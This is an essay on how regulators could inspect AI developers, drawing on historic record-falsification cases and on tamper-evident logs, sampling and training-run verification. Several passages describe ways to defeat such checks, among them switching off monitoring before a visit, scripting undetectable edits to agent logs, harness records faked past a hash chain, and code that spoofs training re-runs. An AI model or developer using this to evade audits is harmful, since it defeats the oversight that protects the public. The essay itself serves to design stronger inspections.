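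Who inspects also affects the result, sometimes more than surprise does. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. They attribute this to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit, and to restaurants concentrating on whatever their usual inspector cares about. Sending a new inspector may therefore help about as much as arriving unannounced, though the 27 percent is a raw difference. Doing both also works well, because a company can't tailor its conduct to an inspector it has never met.

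New inspectors are an advantage only if they know the work. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA has been losing investigators faster than it hires them, which has left it with many who are relatively inexperienced. Inexperience can be a bigger problem on unannounced visits, because an inspector who doesn't understand a process needs help from staff who do. Hinchcliff and colleagues list access and staff availability among the difficulties of such visits. At an AI developer, the one engineer who understands how the company filters its training data may be away that day.

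### What an AI developer could change before inspectors see it

Regulators are unlikely to measure directly how surprise affects inspection results at AI developers. If those results varied as much as those of Las Vegas restaurants, a simple comparison would need about 560 announced and 560 unannounced visits to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Makofske found. With twelve developers each visited once a year, this would take about 93 years.

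A regulator can instead reason from how fast each practice can change. The times in the table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Practice | Time needed to change it | What may remain afterwards | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or logging that somebody switched off | Minutes | A gap in the logs | High |
| Staff using a model before its required test | Minutes to hours, by removing access | Records of earlier use | High |
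| Too few people watching safety alerts at night | Hours to days, by borrowing staff | Old rotas and unanswered alerts | High |
| A required test that nobody ran | Days to weeks | A result dated after the model went into use | Moderate |
| A monitor that doesn't cover some systems | Weeks | Changes to the monitoring code | Low if the warning is only a few days |
| Computing power used in a completed training run | Impossible | The model itself and the cloud provider's bills | Low |
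| Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks, in a completed run | Impossible | The training code and the model | Low |

AI developers can fix lapses in staffing and logging just before an inspection, much as people can wash dirty hands. A manager who hears on Monday that inspectors are coming on Thursday can switch the logs back on and move three engineers to the night shift. The inspectors would have to ask about the previous month to detect this temporary compliance.

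Unlike a kitchen counter, which shows no sign of having been dirty an hour ago, computer systems often record who changed a setting and when. If those records are complete and the developer can't alter them, an announced inspection could reveal that staff had switched off a monitor for six weeks and restored it the day before. Surprise matters most when a developer's logs are unreliable or don't cover what inspectors need to check, such as how carefully staff read alerts.

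Inspectors who arrive unannounced should therefore look first at whatever can change fastest. In the first hour, before they meet the company's lawyers, they could record the state of the monitors and who has access to unreleased models. Makofske suggests that the team split up on arrival, which would work well here because one inspector could watch the alerts desk while another copied the access lists.

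Once a training run is complete, a week's notice of an inspection doesn't let the developer go back and use less computing power or reward the model differently. Unless the authority fears that the company will use the week to change the run's records, it can announce the visit and ask for the engineers who carried out the run to be there. It is likely to learn more that way than by arriving on a day when they are away.

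## How do inspected companies polish or falsify records, and what exposes them?

Companies have polished or falsified their records by leaving hazards out of the official log, revising files they knew inspectors would pick, misdating tests and inventing transactions. Four well-documented cases came to light through an explosion, a colleague's suspicion, a former executive's lawsuit and a rush of withdrawals by investors. Routine inspection may have helped expose the drug company in one of these cases, but the former executive had already sued by then.

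### Two sets of books at the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010 a coal dust explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which had been inspecting the mine, investigated the disaster. Its investigators interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents.

American mine operators must examine their mines every week and before and during each shift, and enter every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. Inspectors use the book to decide where to look underground. Massey also kept production and maintenance books, which it didn't show to inspectors or mine employees. Some hazards appeared only in those books, including the practice of removing water sprays from the machine that cut the coal. The sprays cool hot rock and push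 methane away from the cutting drums, and seven were missing on the day of the explosion. MSHA concluded that the machine was the likely source of ignition.

The two sets of books could contradict each other about the same shift. Associated Press (2011) describes a production report recording that the mining machine had stopped because of poor ventilation and a potentially explosive build-up of methane. The inspection report for that shift recorded no gas problem. Bobbie Pauley, who worked underground at the mine, said, "You put in an inspection report what you wanted the inspectors to see."

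According to Safety+Health's *MSHA*, the agency's coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, said that operators may keep several books as long as they list hazardous conditions in the official one. He cited three dates on which Massey had not done so. The production books were probably more accurate because managers used them to run the mine and needed to know, for example, why the machine had really stopped for two hours.

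American law forbids mine staff from warning anyone that MSHA inspectors are coming, but staff at Upper Big Branch routinely did. Dispatchers testified that they had orders to alert the miners underground as soon as inspectors arrived on the property, and that they would face consequences if they didn't. While the inspectors traveled to the coal face, miners could fix or hide hazards and change the ventilation along the route. The Las Vegas restaurants also used the time between an inspector's arrival and the inspection itself, but inspectors have farther to travel in a mine, and there is more to hide.

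The company also tried to mislead the investigation. Its head of security told investigators that company policy prohibited guards from giving such warnings. The evidence indicated that he had personally told them to give the warnings, and in 2011 a federal court found him guilty of making false statements.

The falsified examination book explains only part of the failure. Inspectors would have learned more from a complete book, but they already had reason to worry about the mine. MSHA had recorded many violations there, and even the official book listed uncorrected hazards and had gaps where examiners had skipped required checks.

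The explosion gave investigators a reason to demand the production books. KUNC's *Mine Disaster Probe Finds Intimidation, False Papers* (2011) reports that these internal books detailed serious safety problems missing from the official reports. Miners' testimony and physical evidence underground confirmed much of what the books described.

### How KPMG prepared the files its regulator would pick

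KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, audits American public companies. Every year, a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a selection of those audits, which it keeps secret until it notifies the firm. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how KPMG obtained the selection early. The firm has admitted the facts in the order.

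KPMG had a strong motive to improve its inspection results, because the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG, and he brought that year's confidential list of inspection targets with him.

The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the listed audits. Staff don't appear to have changed any files in response to it. But Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that they could tailor their answers. KPMG's training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer".

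The next leak came before KPMG had to finalise its audit files. In March 2016 a PCAOB official who was angry about a missed promotion phoned a former colleague who had moved to KPMG and read out the names of thirteen KPMG clients. The firm had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Seven of the thirteen were banks in an internal programme on loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Senior partners had staff go through the seven files and propose revisions. To hide the reason, one partner told colleagues that the work covered all 35 banks in the programme.

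PCAOB inspectors therefore saw files that KPMG had improved after telling investors that the accounts were sound. They made no comments on the general loan-loss allowance, an area where they had often criticised the firm. They considered two of the audits so successful that they wanted to learn why.

After the scheme came out, the PCAOB replaced the banks KPMG had known about with ten others and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work of six. If the leak had made no difference and six of the 17 audits were deficient, the chance that all six would be among the ten replacements is about 2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal, and the findings on the ten banks may have covered more than the general allowance. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of how much better a company can look when it knows what inspectors will check.

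After the improvement, the partner who oversaw inspections worried that if KPMG failed to get the next list, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain why. KPMG got the next list, which had 47 audits on it, in early 2017. "This is information that's too good not to use," said David Middendorf, who ran the group responsible for audit quality.

These audits were still in progress, so extra staff could have improved some of them. The PCAOB would then have seen good work that was real but not typical of the firm. But before KPMG changed the relevant files, Sweet warned one partner about her inspection in a way that made her suspect a leak. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

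KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It also began locking its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report, instead of 45 days. Judging from what happened in 2015, the earlier lock could do a lot to prevent a repeat, at least for completed audits.

KPMG learned from the leak which files the PCAOB would inspect. It already knew that inspectors would come every year, so keeping the date secret would have done little to protect the PCAOB. An AI regulator could also publish its inspection calendar and still learn a good deal, provided the developer can't find out which training runs or models the regulator will examine.

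The same order describes a cruder way of polishing records. KPMG's auditors had to pass exams after their training courses, and many shared the answers. Some went further and changed the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link, and a few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. The training records would still have shown that the auditors had passed.

### Misdated tests at Ranbaxy

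In May 2013, a subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs that sold widely in the United States, pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two Indian factories. It agreed to pay $150 million in the criminal case and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, counts seven charges, including making intentionally false statements to the government.

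Health24's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013) reports that the company admitted some of those statements gave the FDA false dates for its stability tests. A stability test shows whether a drug stays pure as it ages and how pharmacies should store it. An accurate result with a false date can still mislead a regulator, because a tablet that is pure after three months may not be after twelve.

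Ranbaxy also failed to report some problems. *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a law firm's summary of the official announcement, describes incomplete testing records and says the company kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed a stability test. Ranbaxy knew about the failed test but didn't file the alert it should have sent to the FDA.

Dinesh Thakur, a former director at Ranbaxy, uncovered the violations, according to Business Standard. He was entitled to $48.6 million as the whistleblower. *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, another law firm's note, gives his job as director of research information and project management. That post would have let him compare what the company's laboratories had done with what it told regulators, which an inspector visiting one factory could not easily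 do.

By 2008, the FDA had found manufacturing deficiencies at Ranbaxy's Indian plants. It banned about 30 of the company's drugs that year and accused it of falsifying data in 2009. Its inspectors may have known what to look for, because the case number of Thakur's lawsuit dates it to 2007, and the government sees the allegations in suits of this type while they are still secret. The dates alone don't prove that the inspectors depended on Thakur, but it would be wrong to count Ranbaxy as a fraud they discovered unaided.

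### Madoff's made-to-measure records

Bernard Madoff told his clients that he was investing their money in shares and options. He made almost no trades for them and used other clients' deposits to pay those who withdrew money. When his firm collapsed in December 2008, its clients' statements totaled about $65 billion, but the firm had about $300 million.

These figures are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Daniel Bonventre* (2013), an indictment of five of Madoff's employees. A jury found all five guilty on every count the following year, according to the department's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014).

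The ordinary books at Madoff's firm had been false since at least the 1970s, and the firm made another set for each outside review, tailored to its readers. SEC examiners saw about 20 clients instead of more than 4,000, usually the ones Madoff thought they already knew about. They were also shown trades with European partners, timed to match London trading hours, while a European accounting firm was shown trades with American partners. Madoff's staff thought reviewers would find it harder to check with a foreign institution.

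Two programmers automated the falsification of trade records, much as Volkswagen automated its evasion of emission tests. Their programs randomly changed the number of shares and the times of trades, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Two Former Computer Programmers* (2009). The programs also produced fake reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records who holds American securities. Staff took care to make these reports look exactly like real ones.

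An examiner could have exposed Madoff's fraud by asking DTC for its records. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) reports what Kotz found when he investigated the case as the SEC's inspector general. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards and conducted two investigations and three examinations of his advisory business, but it never verified his trading through an independent third party. Its examiners sought DTC's records in 1992 but got them from Madoff. Kotz thinks there is an excellent chance that a request to DTC itself would have uncovered the fraud that year.

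The later attempts failed in much the same way. One examination team drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it, because reading the data would have taken too long. In the other examination, an official contacted a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for settling trades, and it replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The official decided that no follow-up was needed, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. The SEC had contacted the right source but still missed the fraud because nobody acted on the reply.

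A surprise visit might also have helped, though a request to DTC would have worked even if Madoff had known about it a year in advance. In 1992 Madoff's staff needed several months to invent at least three years of account history for one fund. An examiner who demanded the complete client list on the spot would have had a good chance of seeing thousands of accounts instead of 20. The ordinary books also identified the other party to most trades only as "CLEARING BANK", which should have prompted the examiners to ask who it was. But they accepted implausible answers from Madoff on other points, so they might have accepted one here.

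Withdrawal requests finally exposed Madoff. In early December 2008, clients wanted to withdraw about $1.46 billion, but his firm had about $295 million to pay them. He confessed that month.

Madoff's programmers had known for years that the records were false. According to the SEC (2009), they tried to hide the evidence by deleting 218 of their 225 special programs, then told Madoff in 2006 that they would no longer produce false records. They then accepted pay rises of nearly 25 percent and bonuses of more than $60,000 each. They hadn't deleted the monthly backup tapes, so copies of the programs survived.

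### Surprise, a second source or an insider?

| Case | Surprise | Second source | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Big Branch | Visits were unannounced, but staff warned the miners | Production books, obtained after the explosion | Miners testified afterwards, but none had complained to MSHA for about four years |
| KPMG | Leaks gave away the choice of files | Ten replacement inspections confirmed the effect | A partner's suspicion exposed the leak |
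| Ranbaxy | Unclear | Unclear | A former director uncovered the violations |
| Madoff | Might have revealed more clients | Available throughout, but examiners failed to use it properly | Two programmers knew and accepted more pay |

Insiders exposed two of the four frauds, and losses too large to hide exposed the others. Second sources were more useful for proving a fraud than for starting an investigation, partly because inspectors failed to use them. At Madoff's firm, inspectors had a reason to check with DTC but missed several opportunities to do so.

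Surprise has the weakest record in the table, but the cases hardly tested it. Upper Big Branch is the only one known to have involved regular unannounced visits, and there the surprise ended when inspectors reached the mine's property. The KPMG case strongly supports keeping inspection targets secret, because the PCAOB found deficiencies once it examined banks that the firm hadn't prepared for.

Like the incidents at AI developers, these four frauds are known only because something exposed them. They show which methods of deception are possible and what evidence would have revealed them, but not how often companies falsify records or which kind of inspection catches the most fraud.

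Measurements of the gap between records and reality are more useful for that purpose, but rarer. After the explosion, MSHA audited the accident reports from Upper Big Branch and found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it had reported. That ratio can't be generalized to other mines, because MSHA measured it at one that had just suffered a disaster. The ten replacement inspections at KPMG are somewhat more general, because they covered banks that had nothing to do with the leak.

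Companies can also adapt to an inspection without falsifying anything. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found that Chilean public bodies moved their purchases away from auctions, which auditors checked most. KPMG moved its effort towards the files that inspectors would see. After such shifts, what inspectors examine is no longer typical of the rest.

### Building in a second source

The second source needs to be independent of the inspection, and preferably of the company too. Massey kept its own production books but did not write them for inspectors. DTC's records were stronger evidence because Madoff could not edit them, but they were worthless when he supplied them himself. An inspector who wants a cloud provider's logs of a training run should therefore get them directly from the provider.

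An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent. The outside auditor of Madoff's firm pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and even a law-abiding auditor has a reason to overlook problems if next year's fee depends on the company. An authority could remove some of that pressure by assigning auditors to companies at random and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to. This would matter for AI if private bodies did most of the checking, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

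The authority could also rerun a random sample of the developer's safety tests. Suppose a developer submits the results of 200 tests and has falsified 20 of them. If the authority reruns 15 tests picked at random, it has about an 81 percent chance of including at least one of the falsified ones. To be sure of avoiding this, the developer would need to know in advance which 15 the authority had picked, as KPMG knew which of its audits would be inspected.

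If an inspection includes a false result, the authority still has to prove it false. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the settings can alter a score, so an honest result may not repeat exactly. The authority would need the exact version of the model and the original test conditions, and would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to treat as suspicious. Madoff's examiners had an easier task, because they only needed to find out whether the depository held the clients' shares.

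### The case for better paperwork

One reasonable objection is that this account undervalues records. If the threat of inspection leads an AI developer to write down who approved each model and what the tests found, the developer may become safer even if its staff keep these records only to satisfy inspectors.

Writing a hazard down can alert the people exposed to it. Miners at Upper Big Branch had the right to read the examination book, and an honest entry about methane would have warned the next shift. Having to fill in a form can also get people to do the work it describes. An examiner who has to enter a methane reading for a particular tunnel will find it easier to go there and take one than to invent a plausible number every day, at least if somebody occasionally checks.

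Records also help after a failure. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach weeks later because it had kept records of billions of runs. A rule that requires a company to state facts also makes lying about them an offence, and a false date is often easier to prove than an unreasonable risk. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty partly over false statements, and prosecutors charged Madoff's programmers with falsifying books and records.

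These benefits depend on whether anyone inside the company needs the record to be right. Massey's managers needed an accurate production book to judge their output, but they lost nothing from errors in the examination book until the mine exploded. An AI developer's engineers use the log of their training runs to decide what to try next, so they have a reason to keep it accurate. They have no such reason with a compliance checklist that only lawyers and regulators read. Making the checklist more detailed may then take up the safety team's time without anyone learning much about the model.

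KPMG's two-day lock, like the IAEA's mailbox for nuclear fuel plants, makes staff commit to a record before they know whether inspectors will want it. They can still write something false, but they have to do so for every file that might be important.

Bad records can be worse than none. MSHA's inspectors used the examination book as a guide, so a missing entry could send them to the wrong part of the mine. At Madoff's firm, the harm extended to investors. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that the examinations encouraged more people to invest with him. An AI developer that passed an inspection of its paperwork could likewise use the result to reassure customers, who would have no way of knowing how little the inspectors had tested.

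Inspectors can also discourage honest records by fining companies for every hazard they record. Suppose a mine has ten hazards. If the manager records all ten, the company pays ten fines. If the manager records only three and inspectors notice two of the others underground, it pays five. This gives the manager a reason to leave hazards out, and miners at Upper Big Branch testified that management pressed them to do that. An extra fine for concealment and a discount for prompt reporting would weaken that incentive.

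## What can a short-notice document check establish about AI training and deployment?

A short-notice document check can show that an AI developer's records contradict each other, or that a claim in a report is unsupported. It can show that the records are complete only if somebody outside the company recorded the same events. The UK's data protection regulator has reviewed ten developers, largely through their written answers, and many of the changes it secured were to documents.

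### The records an inspector can ask for

A developer's records include documents that people write, such as a memo approving a release, and logs that software generates, such as the list of jobs run on a computing cluster. A manager can rewrite a memo in minutes, but changing a log convincingly takes more work because the forger has to alter every other trace of the same event to match.

| Record | Who writes it | How easily the company could alter it later | What could contradict it |
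|---|---|---|---|
| Run configuration: the data, code and settings for a training run | Engineers, before the run | Easily in a plain file, less easily where a code repository keeps every version | The saved model, if someone repeats part of the training |
| Checkpoints: copies of the model saved during training | Training software | Easy to delete, hard to forge convincingly | Copies that an outside evaluator received |
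| Compute accounts: how many chips each job used, and for how long | Scheduling software, with summaries by finance staff | Summaries easily, job logs with administrator rights | A cloud provider's logs and bills |
| Evaluation transcripts: the model's full answers in a test | Testing software | Easy to delete, laborious to rewrite consistently | An outside tester's results, or a repeat of the test on the same version |
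| Release decisions: who approved a model, when and why | Managers and safety staff | Easily, including the date | Logs of when staff or customers first used the model |
| Monitoring logs: what AI agents did, and which alerts followed | Monitoring software | With administrator rights | Logs at a company whose servers an agent reached |
| Incident reports | Security staff and managers | Easily, especially the wording | The victim's own records |

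The judgements about alteration assume an ordinary software company. A developer that strictly limits who can edit its logs would do better.

Software could also tie many of these records to a particular training run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about a run's data, code, settings, hardware, and start and end times, all linked to a digital fingerprint of the finished model. An inspector could then tell whether the paperwork belongs to the model the company released or to a similar one.

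Plans are weaker evidence than records of what happened. Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an AI agent's configuration shows what it could do, but establishing what it did requires the record of a run. Similarly, a launch procedure doesn't show that staff followed it.

The inspector should first request a list of every model that anyone in the company can use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. A company that chooses which files to hand over can cause this without falsifying anything.

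### Tracing one claim back to its evidence

Suppose an inspector wants to check the sentence "the model passed its biology test before internal deployment". Developers run such tests to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a model passes if it performs poorly enough.

The sentence is too loose to check. Zhao argues that a checkable claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The inspector has to set these before looking at the evidence. Otherwise the company can adjust the meaning of "passed" or "deployment" to fit what the inspector finds.

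The case below is invented. (So is Zhao's own, in which a company claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders.)

1. The inspector fixes the claim. Under the safety framework then in force, the model passes if it solves fewer than 20 percent of 200 tasks. Internal deployment begins when the first employee outside the testing team uses the model.
2. The inspector goes from the summary to the raw transcripts. The summary gives a score of 16.5 percent. The folder contains 188 transcripts, and the model solved the task in 31 of them, which matches. But the testers left out the other twelve tasks as technical failures. If the model had solved all twelve, it would have scored 43 out of 200, or 21.5 percent, and failed. The inspector asks for those transcripts, and for evidence that the testers excluded them before they knew the results.
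3. The inspector identifies the model version. The transcripts carry the fingerprint of a checkpoint from 5 March. Most staff now use a later version, which the developer went on training until 21 March. The developer has no biology test of that version.
4. The inspector compares the timestamps. The testing software dates the transcripts to 10–12 March, and a manager approved internal deployment on 13 March. According to the access log, 40 employees outside the testing team had been using the 5 March checkpoint since 6 March, under the label "experiment".

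The early use contradicts the claim. By Zhao's rule, one authenticated exception is enough to disprove it, even if other records are missing. If the access log had begun only on 13 March, the inspector could not have decided the claim and would have had to name the missing record. It is much easier to disprove a claim like this from documents than to confirm it, because confirming it requires evidence that the log captured every use of the model.

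The untested later version is a more debatable finding, because a safety framework may let a developer rely on an old test after minor further training, and people could reasonably disagree about whether sixteen days of training is minor. Even an identical model can behave differently once staff connect it to new tools or relax a filter, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". The inspector should therefore also compare the settings used in the test with those in daily use.

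All the evidence in this example comes from the developer. If an outside evaluator had received the same checkpoint, the date it arrived would help check the developer's records, and a cloud provider might have logged the test. A developer that owns its data centre and does its own testing may leave no such outside records. Forgery is still harder if different teams control the transcripts, the access log and the approvals, because a forger has to involve three teams instead of one.

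The files also don't show how hard the testers tried, which only a new test could reveal.

### Logs that expose tampering

The inspector in the example relied on dates that an administrator could have changed. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, and it works in three steps.

1. Hash each record. A standard mathematical function turns the record into a short string of characters, its hash. The same record always produces the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash.
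2. Chain the hashes. The software joins each new record to the previous hash before computing the next one. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the formula as h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1}), where r_i is the record, H is the function and ‖ means "joined to". If someone changes record 40 in a log of 1,000, hash 40 no longer fits, and neither do the 960 after it.
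3. Lodge a hash outside the company. An administrator could change record 40 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain would look perfect. The company therefore regularly sends its latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or the regulator. A chain that someone rewrites afterwards will not match the hash that the outsider holds.

An administrator could also delete the end of the log unnoticed, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software for screening AI-designed genetic material. To detect such deletions, the software lets the checker compare the log with a latest hash and entry count kept elsewhere. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the software that checks it, so that person could still rewrite everything without being noticed.

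These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, applies related methods at internet scale. Later designs arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a developer prove that one record belongs to a log of a million by revealing only about 20 other hashes. This helps when the rest of the log is confidential.

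Such a log makes the amount of notice a regulator gives much less important. If a developer has lodged a hash of the log every night since January, it can't alter February's entries unnoticed, even with a month's warning.

However, a hash only protects what the company chose to record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees that nobody can change recorded events without detection, but states that ensuring the record is complete is not one of its goals.

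Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the limit in *Hearsay*, a study of harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent, pass messages between the model and its tools, and write the record of what happened. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

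Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues, using unmodified software, found gaps of this kind, from this or one other cause, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Each of those records looked orderly and showed no sign of a gap.

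Dai and colleagues found the gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness. In one test, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They had fixed the rules for this comparison before the records existed, so they couldn't have tuned the rules to the results. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

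An AI developer often runs the agent, supplies the model and owns the computers, so it may control the second log too. Inspectors could still use that log to find honest mistakes like SWE-agent's, or a false entry by one team, but not a forgery that the company organises.

### How many records does an inspector need to read?

A developer can hand over more transcripts than inspectors can read in a few days, so the inspectors have to sample. If a share f of the records is false and the inspectors read n records at random, the chance that they read at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspectors read 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The formula assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample.

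A false record in the sample reveals nothing unless a reader recognises it as false. If readers recognise a share r of false records, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − f·r)^n. Dai and colleagues measured r by altering one entry in each of 115 agent records and asking AI models and people whether someone had tampered with them. The table applies their results to a sample of 300 records, 1 percent of which are false.

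| Method | False records recognised | Honest records flagged | Chance of catching at least one false record | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| AI model with the best balance | 49% | 5% | 77% | 15 |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 67% | 30 |
| Comparison with an outside record | 97% | 0 of 84 | 95% | Probably few |

The sample would contain about three false records, so an inspector using the AI model would have to investigate about 16 flagged records to find one or two false ones. Another model recognised 85 percent of the false records, but it also flagged 42 percent of the honest ones, or about 125 in this sample. These figures come from carefully altered logs of coding agents, and a clumsily forged test report might be easier to spot.

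Inspectors with a huge volume of logs will be tempted to have AI read them. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The models that Dai and colleagues tested were also overconfident. The share of citations they labelled as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that actually did.

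Random sampling is a poor way to find a single important forgery. If a company has backdated one test report among 10,000 records, a sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would use their time much better by tracing the most important claims, as in the biology example.

A sample of a developer's records can't include a missing one. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). To test occurrence, inspectors start with the developer's records and look for other evidence of the same events. To test completeness, they start with outside evidence and look for the matching records. For example, they could pick 50 jobs at random from the cloud provider's list and ask the developer for the file on each. If a file is missing, inspectors have a lead they couldn't have found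 by reading only the developer's records.

### When AI writes the paperwork

Short notice works because convincing paperwork takes time to write, but language models reduce that time. A model could draft a risk assessment overnight, with detailed reasons for a decision that nobody discussed at the time. Hiding a violation then takes less effort, so it becomes worthwhile even when inspections are less frequent.

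The experiment by Dai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much effort undetectable changes take. They wrote a script to remove, rewrite or invent an entry, for example by turning a failing test into a passing one. The script needed five rounds of repairs before a strong AI model, shown the original beside the altered copy, could no longer pick out the altered one more often than chance. It then produced the 115 altered copies for the test with little further effort. An AI developer has plenty of people who could write such a script.

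A developer may also use AI to write compliance documents without intending to deceive anyone. The text may then describe what the policy requires instead of what the staff did. Such a polished document would be worse evidence than an engineer's untidy notes from the day of the test.

An inspector should respond to both problems by asking for the underlying record of each important factual statement and giving no credit for thorough prose. A model that writes a report in October can't add a hash to the regulator's archive for March or an entry to a cloud provider's log.

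### Checking what went into a training run

A document check can also test how a developer trained a model, because someone else can partly repeat the training calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Shavit (2023) and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) for the idea of re-running part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust.

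*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how this would work for training. The developer hands over its checkpoints, its code and the data it says it used between them. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training from the first to the second. If the result doesn't match the second checkpoint, either the developer's account of that stretch is wrong or the two calculations differed for an innocent technical reason, which the verifier has to rule out.

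Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer has lied about 50. Repeating 20 stretches chosen at random gives about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. This would take 2 percent of the original computing power, or about €10 million if the run cost €500 million. An authority could hardly do that routinely, but it might for a model it had strong reasons to distrust.

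A dishonest developer could try to cheat the re-run by submitting "training" code that overwrites the model with values computed in advance and hidden in the data. The verifier would get a perfect match and learn nothing about the real training, so someone has to read the code as well as run it. Choi and colleagues also considered artificial data points that could push a model in a chosen direction, though there is no known method for making them.

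A successful re-run shows that a declared run could have produced the model, but it doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run. To rule that out, researchers propose compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes adding up the receipts for all workloads. If the sum equalled the total capacity of the data centres, no capacity would have been left for a secret run.

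In a month of 720 hours, for example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs add up to 5.9 million, the developer has to explain the other 1.3 million. Broken chips, idle time or an undeclared training run might account for them. A developer could also inflate the declared jobs to fill the gap, so the records of chip use need to come from a source it can't edit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could produce signed measurements of the work they do.

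Cryptographers are working on a more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, which could let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data or the model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving how the finished model produced an answer, and proofs of training are still at the prototype stage. One system it describes proves that training followed fairness rules, but only for decision trees, which are far simpler than the models behind chatbots.

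An inspector in late 2026 would therefore have to rely mostly on job logs, bills and checkpoints. These should be enough to expose a developer that declared half its real computing power and rented the rest from a cloud company, if the cloud company hands over its figures. They are much less useful against a developer that owns all its chips.

### What reviews on paper have produced

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has carried out a document-based review of AI developers. In its performance report for early 2026, the ICO (2026) said the review focused on developers' written responses to an earlier request for information. It published the results on 8 October 2026, and National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* describes them as the findings of a two-year programme.

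Ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, made or promised changes. The ICO lists these changes as clearer public information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. According to the law firm TLT's summary, *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO had found that companies used vague language, gave little evidence that they needed the personal data they used, and assessed their safeguards in too little detail. In response, developers agreed to update their privacy policies and legal assessments, and to provide evidence that their training approaches worked.

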